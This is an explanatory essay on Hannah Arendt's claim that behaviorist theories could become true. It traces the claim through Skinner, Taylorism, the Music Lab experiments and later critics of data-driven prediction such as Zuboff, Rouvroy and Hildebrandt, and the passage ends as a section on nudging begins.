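# Hannah Arendt's claim that behaviorist theories could become true

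## The sentence, the book and the behaviorism Arendt meant

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-born political philosopher who spent the second half of her life in the United States. Near the end of *The Human Condition* (1958), her main work of philosophy, she wrote that the trouble with modern theories of behaviorism is "not that they are wrong but ...". Behaviorism is the school of psychology that explains what people and animals do by stimuli, rewards and punishments, without appeal to thoughts or intentions. Arendt feared that modern society was making people fit the theory. Some later writers see this happening in mass data collection and in software that picks what people read and watch, while others think she was mistaken.

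The claim appears on page 322, three pages from the end of the book, in its last section, section 45, "The Victory of the *Animal Laborans*". The Latin term means "the laboring animal" and is Arendt's name for human beings seen only as creatures that labor and consume. Just before the claim, she describes a "society of jobholders" that requires only automatic functioning of its members. Their only remaining decision is to give up their individuality and settle into a dazed, "tranquilized" routine. Just after the claim, she says it is conceivable that the modern age, which began with a great burst of activity, will end in the most sterile passivity in history.

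In the second half of the sentence, which is easy to leave out, Arendt calls these theories the best possible way of putting certain obvious trends in modern society into concepts. This makes the claim an assertion about the 1950s as well as a warning about the future. It is also a sort of compliment to the behaviorists, who on this view had noticed something real. But a trend is well short of a law, and on the next page she adds that modern man has not lost his capacities and is not about to lose them.

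Arendt never quite says in 1958 that behaviorism is false. "Could become" implies that it is not yet true, but on page 43 she had already written of an "unfortunate truth about behaviorism", which concerns the size of populations. She probably thought behaviorism was false about what people are able to do but increasingly accurate about what they mostly do.

### Labor, work and action

Arendt studied philosophy in Germany with Martin Heidegger and Karl Jaspers, fled the country in 1933, worked for Jewish refugee organizations in Paris and reached New York in 1941. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hannah Arendt* dates her reputation as a political thinker from *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), her study of the Nazi and Stalinist regimes. *The Human Condition* grew out of lectures she gave at the University of Chicago in April 1956, titled "Vita Activa" (the active life).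 The political theorist Margaret Canovan explains in her introduction to the 1998 edition that the lectures came out of a larger project on the totalitarian elements in Marxism, a book Arendt never finished. So when Arendt wrote the sentence about behaviorism, she had spent most of a decade studying regimes that tried to remake people, and she was not particularly opposed to laboratory psychology.

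The book divides the active life into three activities: labor, work and action. Labor keeps the body alive, and its products vanish almost as soon as they appear. Someone cooks dinner, the family eats it, and tomorrow someone must cook again. Work makes things that last, such as tables, houses and paintings, and so gives people a durable world to live in. Action is speech and deeds among other people that begin something new and show who the doer is. It needs no material and leaves no product, but it does need plurality, the fact that many people share the earth and no two of them are alike. Arendt remarks on page 8 that if human beings were endless copies of one model, action would be a pointless luxury, a "capricious interference with general laws of behavior". This remark anticipates her criticism of behaviorism on page 322.

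Arendt uses "behavior" to mean conduct that follows a pattern or rule expected of everyone. At a tenants' meeting, for example, people arrive more or less on time, sit with their neighbors, complain about the stairs and vote to write the landlord another letter. Anyone who had attended the last three meetings could have predicted all of it. Then a woman who has never spoken before stands up, announces that she will pay no rent until the stairs are safe, and asks who will join her. Neither she nor anyone else knows where this will end. As Arendt (1961) writes in *Between Past and Future*, whoever begins to act has started something whose end he can never foretell. If people tell the story years later, she will be its heroine or its fool, and the story will show who she was, which her attendance at earlier meetings could not.

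A psychologist would object that the woman's speech was behavior too, because psychologists use the word for everything an organism does. Arendt uses it much more narrowly, and readers who miss the difference will think she is making the silly claim that people might one day start to behave. She worries that behavior in her narrow sense could crowd out action until a theory built for such behavior seemed to cover everything people do.

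### What the behaviorists held

Behaviorism was 45 years old when the book came out. The American psychologist John B. Watson had launched it in 1913 by demanding that psychology give up introspection, study only what an observer can record, and aim to predict and control behavior. Its first tool was conditioning, which the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had discovered in dogs. Food makes a dog salivate by reflex. If a signal comes before each feeding, the signal alone eventually triggers the same reflex.

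By the 1950s the best-known behaviorist was B. F. Skinner of Harvard, who worked mainly on behavior that no obvious stimulus sets off. If a hungry rat in a closed box happens to press a lever and a food pellet drops, the rat starts to press more often. Skinner called the pellet a reinforcer, which he defined as anything that follows an act and makes it more frequent. When the pellets stop, the rat gradually stops pressing. If the pellets come only after an unpredictable number of presses, the rat presses fast and continues for a long time after they stop. By rewarding a rough approximation of an act and then closer and closer ones, an experimenter can also train an animal to do something it would never have done unaided.

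The experimenter never needs to know what the rat wants or expects. Past consequences explain the rat's act, and new consequences will change it, so for Skinner prediction and control went together. He accepted that people have thoughts and feelings, but he treated these as more behavior, with the same kinds of causes, and refused to accept them as final explanations. He applied this approach to government, religion, economics and education in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), and to speech in *Verbal Behavior* (1957), which the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked in a famous review.

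Skinner drew the political conclusion most openly in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), thirteen years after Arendt's book. He argued that parents, employers, advertisers, governments and the physical environment already control what people do, whether or not anyone intends it. In his view, anyone who refuses on principle to design that control leaves it to accident or to people with worse aims. Since he thought control was unavoidable, he wanted it to be deliberate, to work through reward and to serve the survival of the culture. He regarded "autonomous man", the inner person who freely chooses, as an idea left over from before there was a science of behavior.

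Arendt would have accepted some of this. In her first chapter she writes that human beings are "conditioned beings", because everything they touch, including everything they make, immediately becomes a condition of their existence. But two pages later she adds that these conditions "never condition us absolutely", and Skinner would disagree with the word "absolutely". In his view, behaviorism was already true of Athenian statesmen and cave dwellers, and a well-designed community only applies it. But if Arendt was right, people have a capacity to begin things, which their surroundings can encourage or weaken, and a community designed on behaviorist lines might produce the very evidence that seemed to confirm the design. Both could take the same docile population as support for their view, so a record of how predictably people act cannot settle the matter alone.

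### The "behavioral sciences"

Arendt may not have had Skinner in mind, although it looks as if she did. She names no psychologist on page 322 or in the earlier pages where behaviorism comes up. On page 43 she uses the word for a condition of society, listing "conformism, behaviorism, and automatism" as things that come with great numbers of people. She thus uses the same word for the theory and for the conduct that would confirm it. On page 45 she criticizes more than a school of psychology, accusing the social sciences, under their new name of "behavioral sciences", of aiming to reduce the whole human being to a conditioned and behaving animal.

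The name was about two decades old but had only just become common. Pooley (2016), in *A "Not Particularly Felicitous" Phrase*, traces it to a 1935 book by the political scientist Arthur Bentley and to the circle around Clark Hull, a behaviorist at Yale, who was using it by 1940. It spread after 1951, when the Ford Foundation, then newly prominent and very rich, chose it for its social science program. The name appealed partly because hostile members of Congress tended to confuse "social science" with socialism. Researchers who wanted Ford money quickly adopted it. No one ever defined it coherently, and Pooley finds that many people used it simply as a substitute for "social sciences". Fontaine, in *Calling the Social Sciences Names*, describes a similar looseness in the 1950s at the University of Chicago, where Arendt gave her lectures. Social scientists of quite different orientations there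 went by the name.

The new money also reached her own field. *The Ford Foundation and the rise of behavioralism in political science* (2012) draws on the archives of the foundation and of the University of California, Berkeley, to show how Ford promoted the "behavioral approach" to politics when few political scientists favored it. Behavioralism, which is distinct from behaviorism, meant the systematic and often quantitative study of what voters and officials do. Behavioralists could ask people for their opinions and reasons, which a strict behaviorist would not have accepted as explanations, and most had no interest in animal experiments.

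Arendt's charge on page 45 fits Hull and Skinner, but it is unfair as a description of all these people. It does not fit a survey researcher who had renamed his department to please a foundation, and even Hull's institute at Yale mixed his learning theory with psychoanalysis and some anthropology. Still, she had not invented the connection. Donald Marquis, the planner behind Ford's choice of words, had belonged to Hull's circle, and Pooley thinks it likely, though far from certain, that he brought the term from there. Bernard Berelson came to Ford in 1951 to lead the program. He aimed both to increase scientific knowledge of human behavior and "to facilitate the application of such ...", according to Empire ADC's guide to his papers, *Ford Foundation records, Behavioral Sciences Division, Office Files of Bernard Berelson, 1951-1966*. A science with the second aim can alter what it studies,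 and on that point Arendt's suspicion does not depend on whether the scientists were behaviorists.

### Where the thought came from

Years before she wrote about jobholders, Arendt had described an attempt to manufacture people who only react. Her essay *The Concentration Camps* (1948), about the Nazi and Soviet camps, argues that total power is possible only in "a world of conditioned reflexes, of marionettes without the slightest trace of spontaneity". She kept the wording in *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that book describes the camps as laboratories in which the regimes tested whether they could reduce the "infinite plurality" of human beings to an interchangeable "bundle of reactions".

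In the same chapter, Arendt calls Pavlov's dog a perverted animal because its trainers had taught it to eat when a bell rang instead of when it was hungry. This is a loose account of the experiment, which was about salivation. A behaviorist sees the conditioned dog as a simple example of how animals learn, but Arendt sees a dog spoiled by its training, so that even an accurate law about its behavior mostly reflects what the trainer did. Most of the thought behind her claim about behaviorism is this same idea applied to people.

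The rest comes from her account of totalitarian propaganda, elsewhere in the same book. Hitler and Stalin liked to present their plans as predictions that a certain class or race was doomed to disappear. Arendt writes that arguing over whether such a prediction is true is like arguing with a would-be murderer about whether his future victim is dead or alive, since he can prove himself right by killing the victim. Her other example is the statement that Moscow has the only subway in the world, which is a lie only as long as the Bolsheviks lack the power to destroy all the others.

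Arendt makes the point most generally in "The Concept of History", an essay in *Between Past and Future*. She argues there that totalitarian rule tends to show that people can base action on any hypothesis, however mad, and that if they act on it consistently "the particular hypothesis will become true, will become actual, factual reality". Two pages later she writes that "social techniques", which in her view had their real testing ground in the totalitarian countries, need only make up a time lag before they do for human relations what engineering has done for objects. The collection came out three years after *The Human Condition*, so the passage is better evidence of what she meant by a theory becoming true than of where she got the idea.

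In the essay, somebody adopts a hypothesis and forces the world to match it, but on page 322 nobody is forcing anything, and the jobholders need never have heard of behaviorism. In 1951 Arendt had insisted that no one could eliminate spontaneity under normal circumstances, because it belongs to life itself, and that outside the camps even a totalitarian state could only imperfectly reduce people to pure reaction. Seven years later she thought that a prosperous society at peace might drift some way toward the same result, without terror and without anyone intending it. She explains this large change some 280 pages before page 322, in a chapter on how making a living became everyone's public business.

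## How Arendt thought a theory of behavior could become true

Arendt starts the chapter with the Greek city-state, to which she compares everything modern. At home, a Greek citizen ruled his wife, children and slaves, whose work kept the household alive. In public, he met other citizens as equals, took orders from none of them and tried to outshine them in speech and deeds. Making a living belonged to the household, and politics, she writes on page 37, was "never for the sake of life".

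In section 6, "The Rise of the Social" (pages 38 to 49), she describes how the border between these two lives broke down. Housekeeping moved beyond the home and became a concern of the whole nation. She calls the resulting sphere the social. In it, making a living is the main public concern and members are expected to conform. On page 46, she writes that modern communities have become societies of "laborers and jobholders". A society fits this description if its members regard whatever they do mainly as a way to support themselves and their families, even if not everyone does manual work. A judge can therefore be a jobholder in this sense.

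When household concerns became public, the discipline of the household spread to public life. Arendt writes on page 39 that members of society must act like one enormous family with a single opinion and a single interest. But this family has no father, and she calls the arrangement rule by nobody. Bureaucracy is her main example, and she warns that it can be as tyrannical as any king. Expectations now control people as orders once did. On page 40 she describes "innumerable and various rules" that tend to "normalize" people, make them behave and exclude spontaneous action.

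The process began among the rich, in the salons of the eighteenth century, where convention identified a person with his rank. In the nineteenth century it identified him with his title, and in mass society, the stage at which the social takes in every group and controls all members equally, it identifies him with his function. Arendt therefore thinks conformism is older than democracy, and she rejects the common view, which she traces to Tocqueville, that equality produced it. Citizens of a Greek city were equals so that they could compete to stand out, whereas modern equality, she writes on page 41, rests on people behaving alike, and standing out has become a private matter.

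Arendt writes about society as if it had a will and an appetite, and the political theorist Hanna Pitkin later objected to this. Arendt's argument doesn't depend on it, because employers, neighbors, hostesses and officials can each favor the usual conduct and frown on the unusual without anyone coordinating them.

### From patterns to a science of patterns

On page 42, Arendt says that economics could become a science only when people had "unanimously followed certain patterns of behavior", so that anyone who broke the pattern counted as abnormal. If one baker gives bread to his cousins, another is feuding with the miller and a third opens when he feels like it, no theory can predict the price of a loaf. Once every baker buys cheap and sells dear, an economist can begin to form one. In a footnote, Arendt adds that even Adam Smith's self-interested trader showed too much initiative for economics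 to be a proper science. Marx got a more consistent system by replacing the interests of individuals with the interests of classes.

The main tool of economics is statistics, which works only for large numbers or long periods. A single deed, such as the storming of the Bastille, appears in the data as a deviation. Arendt objects that deeds give a period its meaning, so a historian who averages them out loses what history is supposed to study.

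Arendt argues on page 43 that as a population grows, the laws of statistics hold better, and people become more likely to behave and less likely to tolerate those who do not. Deeds become less and less likely to "stem the tide of behavior". Statistical uniformity then becomes the political ideal of a society absorbed in routine, and is no longer just a harmless scientific ideal. Economics had covered only some people and some of their activities. On page 45, she writes that the "behavioral sciences" arrive when social behavior has become the standard for every region of life.

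Some 280 pages separate these remarks from the claim about behaviorism, and page 322 doesn't mention statistics or population size, so the connection between the two passages is partly the reader's inference. Arendt gives some support for it, since she refers back to the rise of society on page 321 and returns to statistical laws on page 323. In Section 45, she adds that machines have made work so much easier that "laboring" is now too ambitious a word for what people do, and that a society of jobholders requires them only to function automatically.

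### Three meanings of "become true"

A theory of behavior could become true in several ways. People might become predictable as a group, so that anyone with good records could say what share of them would marry or move house the next year. Individuals might become controllable by reward, as Skinner thought they already were. Or thought and intention might stop mattering, so that a complete account of people could leave out both.

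Predictability in the mass has the most support in the book. Pages 42 and 43 deal almost entirely with it, and on page 323 Arendt reports the social scientists' view that statistical laws "make the multitude behave as it must", however free each individual seems. Taken alone, though, this is a weak result. A post office can forecast fairly well how many people will forget to address an envelope, but that doesn't show that letter writers are automata.

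Although Arendt's sentence is about behaviorism, the text gives surprisingly little support for reading it as a claim about control by reward. Page 322 doesn't describe anyone giving rewards. On page 321, Arendt even treats self-interest as "the last trace of action", because someone who works for gain still has a motive of his own. Her jobholder seems to have lost that motive too, and to function as part of a larger whole more than as someone responding to rewards.

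Arendt comes closest to the idea that thought and intention cease to matter on page 322, where she says that thinking has shrunk to "reckoning with consequences", which electronic machines do better than people. But she says the jobholder must still make one active decision, which is to let go of his individuality. If people have to agree to stop deciding, they can presumably change their minds, and behaviorism would be true of them only while they continued to agree. She most likely feared a population that is predictable in aggregate because its members have stopped thinking about what they do.

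### Do large numbers make people conform?

Arendt's argument on page 43 relies on the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent events settles near its expected value. A short calculation shows that little conformity follows from the theorem.

Suppose each person chooses tea or coffee by tossing their own fair coin. For n people, the standard deviation of the share who choose tea, which measures how far that share typically strays from one half, is √(0.25/n). It is 5 percentage points among 100 people and 0.05 percentage points among a million. The share is a hundred times steadier in the larger group, but each person is just as free, and an observer who bets on what one of them will drink still loses half the time. Arendt is right that deviation shrinks as a share of the population, but the number of people it represents grows from about 5 to about 500.

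If people copy one another a little, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two of them, two people choose alike 55 percent of the time instead of 50. The standard deviation becomes √(0.25 × (0.1 + 0.9/n)), which does not fall below about 16 points however many people there are. People tend to lean the same way, but no one can predict which way. If instead 99 percent of people obey a rule, such as having tea in the afternoon, both the total and the individual become predictable.

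| How people choose | Standard deviation of the share, 100 people | Standard deviation of the share, 1 million people | Chance of guessing one person's choice in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 50/50 | 5 points | 0.05 points | 50% |
| Copying one another, correlation 0.1 | 16.5 points | 15.8 points | 50% |
| Independently, but 99% obey one rule | 1 point | 0.01 points | 99% |

So the argument needs shared rules, which Arendt had supplied on page 40, as well as large numbers. She also claims that larger populations tolerate deviation less, but this is a sociological claim that no theorem supports. She offers little evidence for it beyond the Greeks' belief that a city of action had to stay small and their association of crowds and conformity with Persia. One could as easily argue the reverse. Everyone in a village of 200 notices who has stopped going to church, but hardly anyone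 does in a city of a million. If one percent of people deviate, that is two people in the village and 10,000 in the city, which is enough to start a movement.

Her argument would be stronger if it were based on administration. A state with millions of members cannot deal with each of them separately, so officials write rules for typical cases, and people learn to fit those cases. Her remarks on bureaucracy suggest this argument, although she does not make it explicitly.

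Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested the effects of copying in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so they could compare how the same songs did in eight separate runs.

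In all eight worlds, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than among visitors who chose alone. A song's success also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the visitors who chose alone. In a second experiment the researchers made the counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity, and both effects grew. The best songs, as judged by the visitors who chose alone, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Because the worlds had the same songs and interchangeable listeners, Salganik and colleagues conclude that no further knowledge about either would have removed the uncertainty.

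People within each world made more similar choices, a small and harmless case of Arendt's conformism, and this conformity made the hits harder to predict. That counts against her assumption that conformity and statistical predictability rise together, but not against the version with shared rules, because nobody had taught the visitors which songs to like. Her own examples, rank, office and employment, come with rules that people learn beforehand.

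Copying can also make a crowd easier to steer, at least for whoever controls what it sees. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters showed the songs' true popularity ranking in reverse. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the market as a whole did not settle into the false order.

### The factory as a Skinner box

Arendt asserts that modern life is coming to fit behaviorism, but she never traces this change in a particular institution. Schwartz, Schuldenfrei and Lacey (1978) traced it in the factory. In *Operant Psychology As Factory Psychology*, they compared Skinner's account of how consequences control behavior with the way modern factories control work, and found a close fit. They argued that this fit had not existed before industrial capitalism, and that managers had produced it by reorganizing work on the same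 principles. On this view, a successful application of Skinner's theory does not necessarily confirm the theory, because the application may have changed the institution to fit it.

Barry Schwartz is a psychologist who trained in Skinner's school, and the other two are philosophers. In *Social Science, Ideology, Culture, & History*, an essay for Behavioral Scientist, he recalls how they slowly talked him out of Skinner's view. They persuaded him that Skinner had found only rewards and punishments to matter because he had built a box in which nothing else could.

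*Crowding Out Morality* (Schwartz, 2012) gives a fuller version of the argument. Frederick Winslow Taylor's "scientific management" movement of the early twentieth century split jobs into tasks so small and dull that workers had no reason except the wage to do them well. Managers could then control the work by adjusting the pay, and a person pressing slacks in a clothing factory came to resemble a rat pressing a lever. Schwartz stresses that belief in Skinner's theory would not have been enough to make it true. Somebody had to rebuild the workplace, and could go on to rebuild schools, hospitals and prisons. Anyone who grew up in such a world would be right to think that rewards controlled everybody, but not that this was inevitable.

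This is the best case for Arendt's mechanism, and it includes the control by reward that is missing from page 322. But Taylor published his book in 1911, when Skinner was seven, so Skinner's theory cannot have created the factory. Schwartz argues that Skinner developed the theory in a world where people already spent much of their time behaving as he said they would. That fits the second half of Arendt's sentence, about behaviorism as a description of existing trends, better than the first.

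Schwartz argues that payments can drive out other reasons for acting. Some of the evidence comes from Israeli day care centers, where Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tried fining parents who arrived late. Parents had been late about 25 percent of the time. The rate rose after the fines began, almost doubled by the sixteenth week of the study, and stayed high after the fines ended. Schwartz thinks that parents had felt obliged to be punctual and that the fine turned lateness into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out another explanation, that some parents had feared a worse penalty and learned from the fine that the consequences were minor.

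The clearest measurements of a theory becoming true concern prices. *Idea Technology and Ideology* (Schwartz, 2021) draws on research by Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo about the Chicago options exchange, which opened in 1973. That year, economists published a formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. In the first months, actual prices commonly differed from the formula's by 30 to 40 percent, but between August 1976 and August 1978 they differed by only about 2 percent. MacKenzie and Millo attribute the change to traders who had started to bid from sheets of prices calculated with the formula. These traders made the theory true by using it intelligently, a possibility that Arendt's picture of the passive, tranquilized jobholder leaves out.

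A behaviorist has a good reply to the factory argument. Craftsmen before Taylor also worked for consequences, such as customers' thanks and the respect of other craftsmen. Taylor removed most of these and left the wage, but on this view the theory was true all along. The psychologist Steven Hayes complained in a review that a later book by two of the three colleagues attacked a straw behaviorist whom no contemporary behaviorist would recognize. The title of Schwartz and Lacey's (1984) reply in *Behaviorism* offers a choice between a theory that is "limited but exacting" and one that is "comprehensive but empty". They have a point, because if respect and pride count as reinforcers, the theory covers the craftsman but no longer predicts much about what he will do next.

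Real factory workers were also less like rats than the argument suggests. The sociologists Donald Roy, in the United States, and Tom Lupton, in Britain, studied piecework in the middle of the twentieth century and found that workers together held their output down even though they earned more for each extra piece. They followed a shared rule at least as much as they responded to the wage. That is closer to behavior in Arendt's sense than in Skinner's, although the workers who first agreed on the rule may well have been acting in her sense. Schwartz himself allows that workers may at some point refuse routine work and demand a change, and he treats whether they do as an empirical question.

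### The "more serious" signs

In her next paragraph, on page 322, Arendt turns from behaviorism to "other more serious danger signs" that human beings may be willing to become the animal species from which, since Darwin, they imagine they have come. She thinks people have begun to view themselves the way modern scientists learned to view the earth, as if from a point far out in space, and this worries her. From far enough away, everything people do looks like a process that merely happens. In an example she borrows from a scientist she does not name, the spread of cars would look to such an observer like a mutation in which human bodies gradually grow steel shells.

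As evidence, she points out on page 323 that scientists talk about the "life" of the atom and apply to particles the same statistical laws that social scientists apply to people. She takes this as a sign that people now see their own society from as far off as they see atoms. Some of the borrowing went the other way. According to *The physical modelling of society*, nineteenth-century work on social statistics directly influenced the founders of statistical physics and gave them the confidence to trust a law of large numbers for particles they could not follow one by one. If anything, this helps her case, since it means people had learned to look at themselves this way before they looked at gases.

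Arendt then writes that, "needless to say", people have not lost their capacities and are not about to lose them. People still make lasting things, although this is increasingly left to artists. Scientists still act, and they have known how to organize and act together since the seventeenth century. But they act on nature rather than among other people, so what they do reveals little about who they are and produces few stories. Thought remains possible wherever people live in political freedom (p. 324), although Arendt believes that it is easier to act under a tyranny than to think under one.

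So the capacities survive, but fewer people get to use them. Arendt had a recent reason to believe that the capacity to act remained. The Hungarian Revolution of 1956 broke out while she was working on the book, and people who had lived for years under Communist rule formed citizens' councils. In her introduction to the book, Canovan counts the revolution among the unexpected events that led Arendt to rearrange her ideas.

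## The view that data, nudges and recommender systems are making it true

Arendt thought routine and conformity were making people fit behaviorism, and she mentioned computers only in passing. Later writers give technology the larger role. They argue that companies and governments now record people's behavior closely enough to predict it, and benefit from making it more predictable. Few of these writers quote Arendt's sentence, and the most precise version of the argument comes from computer scientists who don't draw on her work.

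### From Skinner's laboratory to the smartphone

The American social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff has probably done the most to apply Arendt's sentence to technology. She studied with Skinner at Harvard. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff (2019) remembers a sign on the way to his laboratory that read "God is a VI". VI stands for variable interval, a schedule on which rewards arrive at unpredictable times. One of Skinner's colleagues told her that people call an act free only when they cannot yet specify the "vortex of stimuli" that produced it.

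Shoshana Zuboff's first book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), drew on long studies of American workplaces that were introducing computers. She noticed that computers also recorded the tasks they took over. Managers could use these records to monitor their staff, down to keystrokes and bathroom breaks. Lucas writes in *The Surveillance Business* that Zuboff invoked Arendt in her book when she imagined computerized work realizing the behaviorist ideal of a society controlled by surveillance and nudges. She did not think this was inevitable, because workers and managers could also share the records and learn from them.

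The watched worker of 1988 guesses what the manager wants to see, chooses to do it, and stops when she leaves the building. In *Big other*, Zuboff (2015) argues that people are losing this escape because phones, cars and household devices keep recording after work. "Big Other" is her name for the network of devices that record and modify conduct. She thinks that under it people will no longer decide to conform and will have "a lived experience of pure stimulus-response". On the same page she quotes Arendt's passage at length, including the claim that behaviorist theories could become true.

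Most of the article is about two papers by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. Varian welcomes the fact that firms can now observe conduct they could not observe before and base contracts on it. For example, if a borrower stops making her car payments, the lender can remotely prevent the car from starting. Zuboff calls this an "un-contract", and here she makes better use of Arendt than in the long quotation. Arendt held that people need promises because they are free and nobody can be sure what they will do. A lender ordinarily has to trust the borrower's promise to pay or take her to court, but one who controls the ignition does not have to rely on her promise.

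This example shows how a firm can make promises unnecessary, but it is weak evidence for behaviorism. A theory of conditioning isn't needed to explain why a borrower stranded in her driveway isn't driving, and she may still be furious, call a lawyer and organize the lender's other customers.

In the 2019 book, Zuboff quotes the claim again and explains more fully why firms would want to change people. In Lucas's summary, Google at first used search records to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, its investors wanted revenue, and the company began using the records to predict which advertisements people would click. Better predictions earned more money, so firms gathered more kinds of data. Eventually they found they could predict behavior best by influencing it. Zuboff's examples include Facebook's experiments on its users' moods and Pokémon Go, a phone game that sent players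 to businesses that had paid for visitors.

In Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948), the founder of a community run on behaviorist principles admits that behavior, like the weather, is not always predictable, because there are often too many factors to measure and nobody could do the calculations anyway. Zuboff argues that firms now have both the measurements and the computers, and therefore have the technology of behavior that Skinner called for in 1971, "comparable in power and precision to physical and biological technology", though they use it to make money.

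Amrute, in *Sounding the Flat Alarm*, a largely critical review, finds this history of Skinner's influence useful. Audrey Watters, who reviewed the book for the same site, thinks that influence has a longer history than Zuboff allows. Teaching machines built on Skinner's ideas were already a big business in the 1950s and 1960s, and behaviorism stayed in educational software long after psychologists had supposedly dropped it. An executive in that industry told Zuboff that his company used "data pellets" to select good behavior. Skinner's influence on firms is therefore real, at least in education. But Zuboff's evidence is stronger on what firms attempt than on what they achieve, and a firm's belief in Skinner's theory doesn't show that the theory is true.

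### Total possession and total certainty

Zuboff insists that this new power, which she calls "instrumentarian", is not totalitarian. A totalitarian state wanted "total possession" of its subjects, whereas the new firms want "total certainty" about what people will do. She illustrates the difference with two novels. In Orwell's *1984*, the Party is not satisfied until Winston sincerely loves Big Brother. In *Walden Two*, nobody uses force, and the managers look only at behavior. A firm that sells predictions likewise doesn't care what its users believe, as long as it can record and direct what they do. Blue Labyrinths' *Zuboff's Dystopia* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls Arendt's conception of totalitarianism the opposite of Zuboff's dystopia, in which people are numb and helpless more than politically oppressed.

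Zuboff's contrast fits Orwell, whose Party wants converts, better than it fits Arendt. Arendt wrote in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* that totalitarian education aimed to destroy the capacity to form convictions, and she thought the camps tried to reduce their inmates to bundles of reactions. On her account, then, terror and targeted advertising are very different means, but they might produce rather similar people. This places page 322 closer to her book on totalitarianism than the contrast suggests.

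Zuboff also gives a different cause from Arendt's. Arendt's argument depends mostly on conformity, but Zuboff writes that "our conformity is irrelevant to instrumentarianism's success". Personalized software can steer each user differently, and a firm with ten years of one person's purchases can try to predict what that person will do. If such software worked as Zuboff fears, it would fix a weakness in Arendt's argument from large numbers, which covers crowds but not individuals.

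One of Zuboff's own examples, however, looks like old-fashioned conformism. Sesame Credit, a Chinese scoring scheme that began as a pilot in 2015, rated people partly on what they bought and who their friends were. It did not publish its rules, so users guessed at them, and some thought they could raise their scores by dropping friends with low ones. They were working out what was expected of them and adjusting to it, much as guests did in the eighteenth-century salons Arendt described.

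Zuboff explains why people accept all this by citing Arendt's remark that totalitarianism became the curse of its century because it "so terrifyingly took care of its problems". For Zuboff, the problem this time is distrust, and institutions that cannot rely on trust will pay for certainty. In American surveys, the share of people who think most people can be trusted fell from nearly 50 percent in 1985 to 34 percent in 1995 and 30 percent in 2014. But most of that fall came before the internet was widely used, so the new firms may have profited from distrust without causing most of it.

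Lucas has a good objection to the idea that firms seek total certainty. If ten shops each buy a guaranteed $100 sale to the same woman, who has $300 to spend, at least seven of the guarantees must fail. A company funded by advertising therefore needs to predict and direct people only well enough for its many advertisers to keep paying. It still has a commercial reason to make people somewhat more predictable, which is closer to Arendt's "obvious trends" than to Zuboff's guaranteed outcomes.

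### Predicting people without asking them

The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy coined the term data behaviorism for the practice of predicting people from recorded behavior alone, without asking for their reasons. A bank might refuse a man a loan because people who shop at three in the morning default more often. He shops at that hour because he looks after his sick mother at night, but the bank doesn't ask. Skinner used experiments to look for causes, whereas the bank's analyst can use the pattern without knowing why it holds.

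The Brazilian philosopher Hugo Prado connects this practice to Arendt in *Pensar a modernidade tecnocientífica e as implicações do Big Data*. He quotes her claim in Portuguese and reads it together with her attack on the "behavioral sciences" on page 45. He argues that an institution which takes repeated conduct as its standard is working to eliminate human plurality and weakens the political and legal barriers that protect people. The man at the bank can hardly dispute a correlation the way he could dispute a reason.

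Rouvroy had drawn on Arendt in 2008, though more generally. Prado reports that Rouvroy took from Arendt the idea that freedom requires a public space to act in as well as release from constraints. Rouvroy also took up Arendt's view of absolute evil as an attempt to abolish unpredictability and spontaneity. The reference to page 322 is Prado's own.

Data behaviorism could be a great commercial success without making behaviorism true. The bank ignores the man's reasons, but they still explain why he is awake at three. For Arendt to be right, data behaviorism would also have to change the people it describes.

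In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar in Brussels, explains how software might make behaviorist theories true. She starts from the idea that people's sense of who they are comes partly from how others address them. Ordinary language is ambiguous, so a person can usually answer back or take a remark another way. Software addresses people through the options it gives them, which are harder to answer. Hildebrandt adds that such software can manipulate people even when its inferences are wrong, because its owners believe the inferences and rearrange people's surroundings accordingly. If a school's program wrongly classes a boy as weak at mathematics and gives him only easy exercises, he may well become weak at it. This is very close to Arendt's point that people can make a mad hypothesis true by acting on it consistently.

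Hildebrandt uses "incomputable" to mean that anyone can compute the same person in several ways, each of which yields a different identity, and that a person's freedom depends on being able to move among them. She does not mean that only a small core of each person escapes calculation. She draws mainly on Arendt's idea of natality, the fact that people enter the world as newcomers and can begin something new. She does not quote Arendt's claim about behaviorism, but in a footnote citing page 322 she warns that natality "may be destroyed" once people think in terms of behavior instead of action. Her warning goes further than Arendt, who expected human capacities to survive.

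Hildebrandt would keep machine learning but make it "agonistic", so that the people a system will affect can learn how it works and contest its design. If she is right, people can resist a false description before it comes true, a more hopeful conclusion than Zuboff's.

Some people have much less chance to resist than others. Prado cites the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who found that poorer people tend to get quick, cheap judgments by algorithm while the rich still deal with a person. Amrute complains that Zuboff writes mainly about middle-class consumers and says too little about migrants at borders and warehouse workers, whose movements employers track. This control is unequal, unlike in Arendt's mass society, which controls all its members equally. Arendt's jobholder also chooses to let go of his individuality, whereas a warehouse worker follows a timed route that somebody else designed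 because she needs the job.

### The case against nudging

A nudge is a change in how choices are presented that shifts what people choose without forbidding any options or changing their cost much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in *Nudge* (2008). In a standard example, an employer enrolls new staff in a pension plan unless they decline, instead of requiring them to apply as before.

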